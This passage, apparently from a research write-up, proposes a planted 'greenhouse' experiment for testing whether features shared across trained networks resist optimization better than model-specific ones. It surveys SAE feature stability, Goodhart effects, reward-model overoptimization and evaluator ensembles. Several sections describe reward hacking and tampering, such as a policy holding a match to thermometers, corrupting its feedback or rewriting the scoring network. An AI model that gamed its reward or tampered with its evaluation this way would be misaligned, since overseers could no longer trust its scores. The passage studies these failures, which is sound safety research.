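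Some networks represent each input as one vector and each possible answer as another, and the probability of an answer depends on how well its vector lines up with the input's. Language models and many image classifiers end with this step. If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors use every available dimension, an invertible linear map turns one network's representation into the other's.

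The guarantee fails when the probabilities are only nearly the same. In one counterexample, the first network's answer vectors are arranged around a circle, and each input lies near its correct answer. The second network has the same answers in a shuffled order around the circle, with each input still near its correct answer. Lengthening all the answer vectors makes both networks almost certain of the correct answer, so their probabilities converge, but the two arrangements stay as different as before. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence between the networks from 0.89 to 0.0001. A correlation measure that equals 1 for linearly equivalent representations stayed at about 0.001.

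Trained networks can differ in a similar way. Two classifiers of everyday photographs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. Their representations scored 0.55 on the same correlation measure. This is weaker evidence than the simulation because the classifiers did not make nearly the same predictions: the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. Their representations were also restricted to two dimensions. In separate synthetic tests, wider networks learned more similar representations.

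The follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, offers a better test. It compares logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, and proves that networks with close enough logits have similar representations. A small KL divergence guarantees this only if both networks always give every answer at least some minimum probability τ. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 possible answers, roughly the size of a language model's vocabulary, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million.

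This matters when one network, the student, learns to copy another, the teacher. Students that copied the teacher's probabilities could match its predictions and still lose concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher. Students that copied its logits kept more of these concepts. In the greenhouse, similar prediction errors therefore don't prove that two networks share a temperature feature, so the experimenter has to examine their internal representations.

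### A procedure for matching features

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) scored each unit of a language network by its highest correlation with any unit in any other network, so one chance match was enough for a high score. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared five networks and averaged each unit's highest correlation with a unit in each of the others. It then subtracted the same average computed after an approximately random rotation of the other networks' layers. Rotation preserves a layer's information but mixes its units, so the difference measures how much the individual units correspond.

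For the greenhouse, the experimenter can run every trained network on the same new days and record the values of its features. Values are comparable across networks, but directions are not, because each network's axes are arbitrary. (Two SAEs trained on the same network do share its axes, so researchers can compare them by cosine similarity.)

The next step is to align the two networks. The strictest method allows only reordering, rescaling and sign changes, perhaps after ICA. A looser method fits a rotation or a general linear map between the networks on some days and compares them on others. With a general linear map, a feature counts as shared if the other network contains the information anywhere, even if no single unit there resembles it. The choice of method can change which features count as shared, so it belongs in the definition of "shared".

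The experimenter then pairs features one to one to maximize the total correlation, as in the mean correlation coefficient but with a second network in place of the planted latents. One-to-one pairing prevents a single feature from being matched to many, but it can miss features that another network has split or duplicated.

Two features count as a match only if their correlation exceeds a threshold, which should be set against a chance baseline such as random rotations or untrained networks. A match must beat this baseline, but beating it doesn't establish that the features are the same. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, the best match among 16,384 random directions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.14, so a threshold of 0.7 excludes nearly all chance matches. But an equal mixture of temperature and an independent humidity variable correlates with temperature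 at 0.707. With a threshold of 0.7, the mixture and temperature would be treated as the same feature, even though a search on the mixture would favour hot, humid days.

The choice of days for matching features matters just as much. If two features each have a correlation of r with the temperature, their correlation with each other must be at least 2r² − 1, which is about 0.8 for r = 0.95. On ordinary days, every accurate temperature feature would therefore match one in any other network that has one, leaving no accurate model-specific features to compare with the shared ones. Matching on days when the program sets the temperature and lamp independently avoids this problem. T and T + L have a correlation of 0.987 on ordinary days but only 0.707 on those days.

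Finally, each feature's score is the share of other networks that contain a counterpart. This score is unreliable when few networks are compared. A feature with an 80 percent chance of appearing in any given network has a 13 percent chance of appearing in all of nine others, and about a 1 percent chance of appearing in all of twenty others.

### Features that come back and subspaces that do

The most detailed measurements of reappearance come from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if some direction in that run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. The average feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Around half the features were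 stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of runs, and up to a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8 percent, where it levelled off.

The reappearance of features across runs seems to reflect something GPT-2 learned, because the share of stable features collapsed when the researchers repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, so checking whether a feature is stable requires a second run even when its description is convincing.

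Removing stable features also damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. But stable features were active more than twice as often, on 0.44 percent of tokens against 0.18, and they tended to respond to phrases and grammatical roles, while unstable features tended to respond to fragments of spelling. A comparison of shared and model-specific features could therefore easily become a comparison of common and rare ones. Matching the two groups for accuracy beforehand prevents part of this problem.

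A feature's reappearance rate also depends on the method used to extract it. On GPT-2, only 0.3 percent of a standard SAE's features were unstable, compared with 9.8 percent for TopK, although the standard SAE reconstructed the activations less well. By contrast, Song and colleagues had found TopK the more consistent design in their small synthetic test.

The directions of unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than those of stable features and spanned very similar regions in different runs. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic model with 100 planted directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty could point anywhere, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight directions. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features for the other 20 reappeared with a probability of about 0.25 and matched the planted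 directions poorly.

The theorem behind Song and colleagues' result explains the failure. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so different combinations of them can give the same sum, and the data no longer determine a unique set of directions. The runs can therefore find the same plane but different directions within it.

That can be only part of the explanation. Two directions in a plane pass the 0.7 threshold if they are within about 46 degrees of each other. If each run had placed 20 random directions in the plane, a feature from one run would have had a match in another more than 99 percent of the time. Many of the learned directions must therefore have pointed partly out of the plane. The researchers' measurements fit this, since the learned regions were more alike than chance would produce but not identical. They also caution that the mechanism may not account for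 every unstable feature in a real language model.

Networks that share only a subspace encode the same set of variables but don't share a direction for any one of them. All the greenhouse networks might contain the plane of temperature and lamp brightness, each with its own axes. A search needs a single number to maximize, so somebody has to pick a direction within the plane, probably using labelled days. The labels would then determine the proxy's direction, and the similarity between networks would support only the choice of plane.

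### When matched features act differently

Two features can have the same direction and still respond to different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings, Li trained five sparse autoencoders on the same layer and paired their features one to one by direction. Li then removed a feature and its match separately and recorded how each removal changed the network's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

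The pass rates were 12, 41 and 70 percent. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random directions, so the matching found real counterparts. But in the worst setting, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though both their output directions and the directions they responded to had cosine similarities above 0.7.

A formula for the same error, measured at the layer where the removal takes place, explains why direction is not enough:

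error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ measures how similarly the features activate across image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. When the features are equally strong and both similarities are 0.9, the error is 0.38, above the limit of 0.25. This calculation takes less compute than the full test and mispredicted its result for at most 1.3 percent of pairs on the first test images.

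Li's test concerns how a feature affects the rest of the network, whereas a search in the greenhouse exploits how the readings affect the feature. A corresponding test would vary the lamp, the temperature and individual instruments one at a time, and count two features as the same only if they change by similar amounts.

### What the networks should differ in

The SAE experiments above mostly repeated the extraction on one fixed network. They show which features an SAE reliably finds in that network, but a second network might not contain them. The proposed test needs separately trained networks, which can differ in at least four ways.

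| What changes | Accidents that it varies | What the networks still have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Starting weights and the order of the data | The sample of days, the architecture and the task |
| Sample of days | Chance patterns in one training set | Every regular pattern in the greenhouse |
| Architecture | Which functions a network learns most easily | The data and the task |
| Training objective | Which readings the network has to predict | The instruments and the world behind them |

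*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* varied both the training data and the starting weights. The guarantee that Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2026 covers different architectures, as long as the networks have the same possible answers and final representations of the same size. Changing the training objective may be the best way to expose a decoy. The one-unit network that learned T + L would learn it again with new starting weights or a new sample of days. If it were trained to predict only the thermometer readings, it would weight them more heavily than the light meter readings, and the resulting feature would differ from T + L on days when the lamp was set independently.

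The greenhouse stays the same even with all four changes. If the lamp followed the temperature throughout every network's training, the networks may all have learned to rely on the lamp, much as image classifiers trained in similar ways can share fragile features.

A workable design might cross two architectures, two objectives and two samples of days, with five seeds for each combination, which makes 40 networks. The experimenter should then report how often each feature reappears in the other networks, separately for each kind of change. A feature found in all 19 other networks with the same objective, and in none of the 20 with the other, has an overall rate of 49 percent. A feature found in about half the networks of every kind could have the same overall rate, but there is no reason to expect the two features to behave alike under optimization.

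## Optimizing against a learned feature and scoring the result

After training the networks and sorting their features into shared and model-specific ones, the experimenter optimizes each feature. The result depends on what the search may change, how strongly it optimizes and how the experimenter scores the outcome.

### Three optimizers

The simplest optimizer is best-of-K selection. The program generates K ordinary days, the network reads the instruments on each, and the search keeps the day with the highest proxy score. The search doesn't alter the days, so it can find only days that the program could generate. In the hidden-bit greenhouse, one day in 40 is cold with a bright lamp, so a search through 40 days will probably include one. If such days were one in a million, the search would need about 700,000 candidates for a 50% chance of including one.

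Gradient ascent starts from one day's readings, calculates which small change would raise the feature fastest, makes that change and repeats. Nothing limits the result to readings that a real day could produce. As with the aircraft wings in *WingBench*, the search may end at an input that the model overrates, which *Diversity By Design* (2025) describes as an important limitation of using learned models for design. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) deliberately uses gradient ascent to find overrated inputs, then trains the model to rate them lower. But *Design-Bench* (2022), a benchmark for this kind of design problem, found that even the simplest form of gradient ascent worked comparatively well.

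The third optimizer is a policy, a rule for choosing actions inside the greenhouse. It can change latents as well as readings, for example by turning up the heater, switching on the lamp or holding a match under a thermometer. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by rewarding actions that lead to a high proxy score.

Each optimizer needs its own measure of pressure. For best-of-K, the measure is K itself or the KL divergence of the selected days from ordinary ones, which is

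ln K − (K − 1)/K

in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits. The best of 10 days is 1.4 nats from ordinary days, the best of 1,000 is 5.9, and the best of 60,000 is 10. For gradient ascent, the natural measure is the distance the readings have moved, or the number of readings flipped if they are binary. For a policy, it could be the number of actions or the KL divergence from the starting policy. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use another measure. In one of their two training methods, the policy gets a bonus for acting randomly, with weight α, and they define pressure as e^(−α), which approaches 1 as the bonus disappears.

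These scales aren't interchangeable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimized language models against a learned judge and found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-K to get the same improvement. They advise against using KL divergence to compare different optimizers. In the greenhouse, the experimenter should therefore compare shared and model-specific features under the same optimizer. The experimenter should also put all features on a common scale first, because gradient ascent can behave differently for a feature and its cube, even though best-of-K picks the same day for both.

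### Scoring tampering separately

If a policy gets a high proxy score on a day that began cold, it may have heated the air, switched on the lamp or held a match to the thermometers, and the proxy score alone doesn't show which it did.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the reward a designer intends from the reward an agent observes. In its running example, an agent on a grid gains points for pushing diamonds into a goal area and loses points for pushing rocks there. The agent could also raise its observed reward by corrupting the information the reward function receives about the grid, or by altering the reward function itself. In the greenhouse, an agent could corrupt the information by holding a match to a thermometer, or alter the function by rewriting the network's weights. A designer can prevent the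 rewriting by running the network outside the greenhouse.

*REALab* (2020) describes a simulator built to study such tampering. It stores the agent's feedback in physical blocks that the agent can push or throw, while the designer specifies the true reward separately. In a task from a companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), the agent is supposed to collect apples. Moving one block corrupts the feedback for the next time step, and moving another corrupts all later feedback. A greenhouse could include both kinds of tampering by letting the policy disturb a single reading or permanently bend a thermometer.

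To separate tampering from other errors, the program can take the latents as the policy left them and generate the readings that untouched instruments would have given, with the same random errors. Let f(x) be the feature's value on the actual readings, f(x₀) its value on the untouched ones, and T the true temperature in the same units. Then

f(x) − T = [f(x) − f(x₀)] + [f(x₀) − T]

The first bracket is the part of the gap due to tampering, and the second is the feature's error on genuine readings, including any error due to the lamp. If the true temperature is 1 and the feature reads 6 but would have read 3 with untouched instruments, the gap is 5. Tampering accounts for 3 of that, and the feature's error on genuine readings accounts for the other 2.

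Separating the two kinds of error matters for the comparison because a feature could resist one and not the other. A match causes little error in a feature that averages many light meters, but the lamp can easily cause a large one. The separation matters even more for gradient ascent on the readings. Overwriting a reading leaves the temperature unchanged, so the true score stays the same for every feature, good or bad. Experiments of this kind should instead measure how far the search has to move the readings to raise the proxy score by a given amount.

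### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the ways in which a proxy can fail into four kinds, and each optimizer tends to produce different ones.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Choosing the day with the highest temperature reading favours warm days, but also days when the instruments read too high. Best-of-K produces this effect even when K is small, and it occurs with every imperfect proxy.

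Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search reaches conditions in which the usual relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. The learned relationship may be a simplification that works only on ordinary days, or the world may behave differently at the extremes, as when a thermometer reaches the top of its scale. Best-of-K reaches these conditions only when K is large enough to include unusual days, while gradient ascent can reach them in a few steps.

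Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. In the hidden-bit greenhouse, the lamp agrees with the temperature on 95 percent of days, so a day selected for its bright lamp is warm 95 percent of the time. If a policy instead switches on the lamp on a randomly chosen day, the day is warm only 50 percent of the time, because switching on the lamp by hand removes its correlation with the temperature. Manheim and Garrabrant also count setting the measurement directly as a causal effect, which includes the match under the thermometer and the edits made by gradient ascent.

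Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals, so none of the three optimizers produces it while only raising the proxy score for the experimenter. To study it, the experimenter would have to add such an agent, for example a policy that gains from cold days and knows that someone will later choose days by the feature. That policy could then make the lamps bright on cold days.

| Optimizer | What it may change | Measure of pressure | Goodhart effects to expect |
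|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | Nothing; it chooses among ordinary days | K, or ln K − (K − 1)/K | Regressional, then extremal as K grows |
| Gradient ascent | The readings | Distance moved, or readings flipped | Extremal and causal |
| Policy | Latents and readings, through its actions | Number of actions, KL divergence or e^(−α) | Causal above all; adversarial if it has other goals |

### When the error follows a normal distribution

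For regressional Goodhart, the size of the loss can be calculated exactly. Let the proxy score be the true score T plus an independent error E, where both are normal with an average of zero. Gao and colleagues give the expected true score of a candidate whose proxy score is s:

E[T | s] = s × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

If the true score T and the error E have equal variances, on average half of the proxy gain from selection is a gain in true score. This is because, when T and E have the same distribution, they are equally likely to have contributed the larger share of a high total. With variances of 1, the best of 1,000 candidates has an average proxy score of 4.58 and an average true score of 2.29. Selecting with a perfect proxy would give an average true score of 3.24.

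*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) expresses the same result through the correlation ρ between the proxy and true scores. When both scores are standard normal, the expected true score of the selected candidate is ρ times the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. If the true score and the proxy's error have equal variances, ρ is 0.71. Matching the expected true score that a perfect proxy achieves with K candidates then takes about K² candidates when K is very large, but fewer when K is small. For example, matching the best of 10 takes about 42 candidates rather than 100.

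This formula implies that if temperatures and features are jointly normal, two features with the same correlation with temperature will have the same expected true score at every K. The proposed test could then never show a difference between shared and model-specific features that start out equally accurate if it used only best-of-K. The experimenter needs a world with some other kind of error, or an optimizer that does more than select.

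The true score also never falls in this case, provided that the proxy tracks it at all on ordinary days. This remains so when the error depends on the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the two to have a covariance c. At high levels of the proxy, the real share of the gain is then

(Var(T) + c) / (Var(T) + Var(E) + 2c)

which is positive whenever proxy and target are positively correlated. They also prove that the correlation among the selected candidates shrinks toward zero even as the true score keeps rising. A scatter plot of the top candidates may therefore show almost no relationship between the two scores, although the optimization is still working.

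### When the error has a heavy tail

An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Extreme errors are then common enough to dominate the search.

A simple calculation shows how rare, large errors can make a feature that looks accurate fail. Suppose that temperature is standard normal and two features each equal the temperature plus an error with a variance of 0.1, so both have a correlation of 0.95 with the temperature. One feature's error is normal. The other feature's error is zero on 999 days in 1,000, but on the remaining day a loose wire adds 10 to the feature.

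| Candidates | True score, normal error | True score, rare faults | Proxy score, rare faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.47 | 1.52 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 2.39 | 2.27 | 3.22 |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 1.37 | 7.69 |
| 3,000 | 3.38 | 0.89 | 10.39 |
| 10,000 | 3.67 | 1.50 | 11.50 |

With 10 candidate days, the feature with rare faults is slightly better. With 1,000, at least one day has a fault 63 percent of the time, and whenever one does, the search picks a faulty day. The true score recovers at 10,000 because about ten days then have faults of the same size, and the search picks the warmest of them.

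If the faults vary in size and have a heavy tail, this recovery does not happen. The day with the largest fault is selected, and its temperature is just average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They model optimization as requiring the proxy score to exceed a threshold, then raise the threshold without limit. If the error is independent of the true score, and its tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the true score's, the expected true score returns to its ordinary average. If instead the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, and the true score has no upper limit, the expected true score grows without limit.

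When the error depends on the target, optimization can be worse than none. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyze a target that is never negative and averages 1, with an error that tends to be large when the target is small. In a greenhouse, for example, frost might make a thermometer read far too high on the coldest days. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects for frost, and the expected target falls toward zero, its minimum. In one version of their example, the expected target is about 1/400 once the proxy score exceeds 20. The expected target falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because in this model a large error is then stronger evidence of a small target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call cases "weak" when further optimization is useless and "strong" when it does harm.

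Heavy tails also make KL divergence an unreliable limit on optimization. Suppose that an error above 10,000 occurs on one day in 100 million. A policy that makes it occur on one day in 1,000 raises the average proxy score by at least 10, yet its KL divergence from ordinary behaviour is only about 0.01 nats. By comparison, choosing the better of two ordinary days produces a KL divergence of 0.19 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed error, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score with a KL divergence as close to zero as desired.

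Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models, networks that score a language model's answers. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one plot for random text was ambiguous. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed but doesn't prove it, because nobody knew the true scores. Kwa and colleagues also think real errors are probably not independent of the target. In the greenhouse, the experimenter can subtract the temperature from the feature to get the error, then examine its tail directly, including whether it grows on cold days.

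### When resources run out

A policy can also lose true score without any noise or heavy tail. Suppose it has one unit of power to divide between a heater and a lamp, with h going to the heater and l to the lamp. The true score is h, and the proxy score is h + 1.2l. If the policy starts with both at zero and follows the steepest increase in the proxy, it raises both until h is about 0.45 and l is about 0.55, when the power is used up. After that, it can raise the proxy only by moving power from the heater to the lamp. It ends with all its power in the lamp and a true score of zero.

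Karwowski and colleagues explain Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning geometrically, describing each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward increases steadily in one direction through it. If the directions of the proxy and true rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, optimizing the proxy raises the true reward at first. When the optimization path reaches a face, it has to turn, and after some turns the true reward falls.

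One set of experiments used small simulated worlds with randomly chosen true rewards and proxies at varying distances from them. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. This is common enough to matter, though most showed no such drop.

### Counting flips in the hidden-bit greenhouse

The greenhouse has many copies of the temperature signal, but they may not protect it from tampering. Suppose the day is warm, all twenty thermometers read 1, and a search flips readings to make the network classify the day as cold. On a cold day, when all the thermometers read 0, it takes the same number of flips to make the network classify the day as warm.

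| What the network computes | Flips needed to fool it |
|---|---|
| The reading of one thermometer | 1 |
| A majority vote among one corner's five thermometers | 3 |
| A majority vote among the four corners' verdicts | 9 |
| A majority vote among all twenty thermometers | 11 |

All four networks have the same twenty thermometers available, but the extra thermometers protect a network only if it uses them, and training may do little to encourage that. A vote among the five thermometers in one corner is already right on more than 99 percent of days, so using the other fifteen would barely improve the network's predictions. Even a network that uses all twenty is easier to fool if it first reduces each corner's readings to a single decision.

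The count also assumes that the search must change the readings one at a time. If a network takes a majority vote among all twenty thermometers and twenty light meters, and all of them read 1, changing the result by direct tampering takes 21 flips. But a policy that switches off the lamp changes about 18 of the light meters in one action and needs only about three more flips. If the network relies on the light meters alone, switching off the lamp is enough. Extra copies of the decoy make direct tampering harder, but they don't stop a policy from changing the decoy itself.

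### A gold model in place of the truth

The experiment by Gao and colleagues is the historical template for measuring proxy and true scores as optimization pressure increases. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers from a language model, and they used its 100,000 comparisons to train and check smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy, using best-of-K with up to 60,000 candidates or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score throughout.

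The gold score typically rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β as constants fitted for each proxy, the curve for best-of-K was

gold score = d(α − βd)

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, so the KL divergence at the peak is a quarter of the KL divergence at which the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They attribute most of the decline, which β controls, to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. They link regressional Goodhart to the difference between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold scores.

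Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a larger version in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* and measured how the peak depends on training data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score over all budgets grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over that 500-fold range, √(log M) increases by only 40 percent. Because more data still helps, shared and model-specific features should come from networks trained on equal amounts of data.

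In both experiments the gold model is a neural network, and it may share mistakes with the proxies. Gao and colleagues list this as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings. Reddy M and Karmakar avoided the problem by using short computer programs as candidates. A program's true score was the fraction of eight test cases it passed. The proxy was a simple regression whose only inputs were the program's length and which instructions and pairs of instructions it contained.

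Averaged over 60 tasks, a randomly chosen program had a true score of 0.079. When the search selected programs by running them, the true score rose steadily with the number of candidates, reaching 0.831 at 2,048. When it selected by the proxy, the proxy score kept rising, but the true score peaked near 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 at 2,048. The decline erased most of the gain, though the chosen program was still slightly better than a random one.

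The decline didn't recur in a larger version with about 10 billion possible programs, for which Reddy M and Karmakar had written down their predictions in advance. With a weak proxy, the true score peaked at 0.191 with 256 candidates and was 0.184 with 4,096, a difference that chance could easily explain. With a stronger proxy, the true score was still rising at 4,096 candidates. An exact check shows that the true score can really rise and then fall, but it doesn't always do so at these levels of optimization.

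Accuracy on ordinary candidates also predicted the results poorly. The weak proxy's correlation with the true score was about 0.50, so the normal formula predicts half of the perfect checker's gain, but with 4,096 candidates the proxy achieved about a third of the perfect checker's score. In a separate test where language models judged code, the correlation was 0.12, yet choosing among 32 candidates achieved 74 percent of the best possible score. Two features matched by correlation alone may therefore still be unequal among the highest-ranked days.

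### Outcome measures

For each feature and optimizer, the experimenter plots the proxy and true scores against pressure and records at least three quantities:

- The true score at a fixed budget. In the table of loose-wire faults, at 1,000 candidates, it is 1.37 for the feature with rare faults and 3.09 for the one with normal error. Dividing by the score that a perfect proxy would reach at the same budget, here 3.24, shows how much of the available gain each feature captured.
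- The budget at which the true score peaks. For the feature with rare faults, this is around 140 candidates. If the true score is still rising at the largest budget, the experimenter can say only that the peak lies beyond it.
- The gap between proxy and true score. At 1,000 candidates it is 6.3 for the feature with rare faults and 0.3 for the other. The scores need common units, which the experimenter can set on ordinary days before the search begins.

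No single measure is enough, because the true score may peak late but at a low value, and a large gap may do no harm if the true score is still rising. Karwowski and colleagues also measure the drop from the peak true score to the final one, on a scale where the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1.

The policy case also needs a standard of comparison, because a low temperature may only mean that the heater was weak. In *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026) first generate an optimal policy and then build control tasks around it, so they can calculate exactly how far each action falls short. They also test policies in a series of nested boxes around the training region to measure how performance changes with distance from it. A greenhouse designer could similarly calculate the warmest reachable temperature and measure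 how far each policy falls short of it.

Noisy measurements make peaks easy to misjudge. One of Reddy M and Karmakar's planned tests compared the true score at the largest budget with the highest score among 13 budgets, but they later rejected it as invalid. Even if the real curve were flat, the highest of 13 independent measurements would exceed the last by about 1.7 standard errors on average, which would look like a decline. A fairer method is to locate the peak using some of the search runs and measure the drop using others.

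Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that, for real general-purpose systems, nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimization starts to do harm. In a planted world, the experimenter can find that point for hundreds of features after the search, then check whether anything measured beforehand, such as how many networks share a feature, would have predicted it.

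## Which errors agreement between models removes

Averaging the temperature features of ten networks can cancel errors that only one network makes, but not errors that all ten share. For example, all ten features may read too high on the same days, perhaps because they all respond to the lamp. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculated how much of each kind of error remains when a search maximizes the average output of an ensemble (a group of models whose outputs are combined). They studied ensembles of AI judges and reward models, but the same mathematics applies to temperature features.

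### Splitting the error in two

Put every feature on the same scale as the temperature and subtract its average error. Network j's reading on a given day is then

rⱼ = T + c + uⱼ

where T is the true temperature, c is the shared error and uⱼ is the model-specific error. Suppose that c and all the u's are independent of one another, and that the u's have the same variance, Var(u). The average reading of J networks is

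r̄ = T + c + (u₁ + … + u_J)/J

The sum of the u's has a variance of J × Var(u), and dividing the sum by J divides its variance by J². The error of the average therefore has the variance

v = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Now define the disagreement D as the average squared distance between the networks' readings and their mean. Subtracting r̄ from rⱼ cancels both T and c, leaving only uⱼ minus the average of the u's. The expected disagreement is

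E[D] = Var(u) − Var(u)/J = ((J − 1)/J) × Var(u)

Disagreement therefore contains no information about shared error. If Var(c) is 0.1 and Var(u) is 0.9, ten networks have an expected disagreement of 0.81, but the error of their average has a variance of only 0.19. If the two variances are swapped, the disagreement falls to 0.09 and the average's error variance rises to 0.91. Each network is equally accurate in both cases, but the average is much less accurate in the second, where the networks agree more closely.

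### How far selection overstates the truth

Suppose a search picks the best of K days by the average reading r̄. Afrin and Shihab prove that the reading on the chosen day exceeds the true temperature, on average, by at most

√(2v ln K)

The error of the average, z, is assumed to be sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. Formally, the average of exp(λz) is at most exp(λ²v/2) for every λ. The distribution from which the search draws its candidates and the weight given to each network must also be fixed in advance. The errors on different candidates need not be independent.

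The proof bounds the average of the largest error among the K candidates, which the chosen day's error can't exceed. For any positive λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of exp(λz) over all K candidates, and that sum averages at most K × exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the largest error averages at most (ln K)/λ + λv/2. This is smallest when λ = √(2 ln K / v), which gives the bound √(2v ln K).

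The table applies it to a search through 1,000 days. For comparison, the last column gives the expected overstatement when the temperature is standard normal and the errors are normal and independent of it.

| Var(c) | Var(u) | Networks averaged | v | Upper bound | Overstatement if everything is normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.00 | 3.72 | 2.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.19 | 1.62 | 0.56 |
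| 0.1 | 0.9 | Very many | 0.10 | 1.18 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.91 | 3.55 | 2.13 |

The third row doesn't fall to zero because every network contributes the same c, which averaging doesn't reduce. As more networks are added, the remaining error gets closer to c alone, and the search then favours the days on which c is largest. A longer search makes this worse, raising the bound for very many networks from 1.18 with 1,000 candidates to 1.66 with a million.

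A second bound, twice the first, limits how far the true temperature of the day the search selects can fall below that of the warmest candidate. For a single network it is 7.43, which is too loose to be useful because the warmest of 1,000 days is only 3.24 above average. The actual loss in the normal case is 0.95 for one network, 0.27 for ten and 0.15 for very many.

The assumption about tails matters more than the looseness of the bound. The feature with a loose wire, described earlier, also had an error variance of 0.1, but with 1,000 candidates it overstated the temperature by 6.3, well above the bound of 1.18. Afrin and Shihab warn that covariance alone guarantees nothing about the tails.

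The bounds extend to searches that choose each candidate using earlier scores, provided the error stays centred on zero and sub-Gaussian at every step. A policy that learns to switch on the lamp violates this condition because it makes c positive on nearly every day it produces.

### Why the scores cannot reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that researchers cannot estimate Var(c) from the networks' readings without further assumptions, however many readings they collect.

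Let M be the amount by which the lamp is brighter than the air temperature T predicts, and suppose network j reads T + 0.3M + uⱼ, where uⱼ is that network's individual error. If the designer wants the air temperature, the networks share an error of 0.3M. If the designer instead wants the temperature of the leaves, which the lamp also warms, and this equals T + 0.3M, the networks have no shared error. The readings are the same in both cases, so any statistic computed from them is also the same.

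The general proof has the same form. Take any quantity h that averages zero over the candidates. Add h to the target and subtract it from the shared error:

(T + h) + (c − h) + uⱼ = T + c + uⱼ

The shared error has changed, but the readings and the disagreement between them stay the same. Training more networks or comparing them more cleverly therefore can't help detect the change.

The strongest reason for planting latents is that the program has stored T, which settles which description of the greenhouse is correct. The experimenter can subtract T from each network's reading and compare the errors. The covariance between two networks' errors is exactly Var(c). With 100 networks, the average error on each day equals c plus a remainder with a variance of only 0.009, so the experimenter can check whether the lamp was bright on the days with the largest shared errors.

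Structural assumptions can partly overcome the limit. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that judges' scores depend on a hidden quality and on hidden confounders, and tries to separate them without labels. Like the greenhouse, its synthetic tests plant the hidden variables, in this case a binary quality and a binary confounder, and they use five simulated judges. In one test, the method's accuracy stayed high as the confounder grew stronger, while averaging and majority voting got markedly worse. In another, the confounder dominated the correlations between pairs of judges, and the version of the method that relies on those correlations fell toward chance. Statistics involving three groups of judges at once still contained enough information to find the quality. A greenhouse would be a harder case, because a decoy has to track its target, while the confounder in that second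 test was independent of the quality.

### When the reference is noisy

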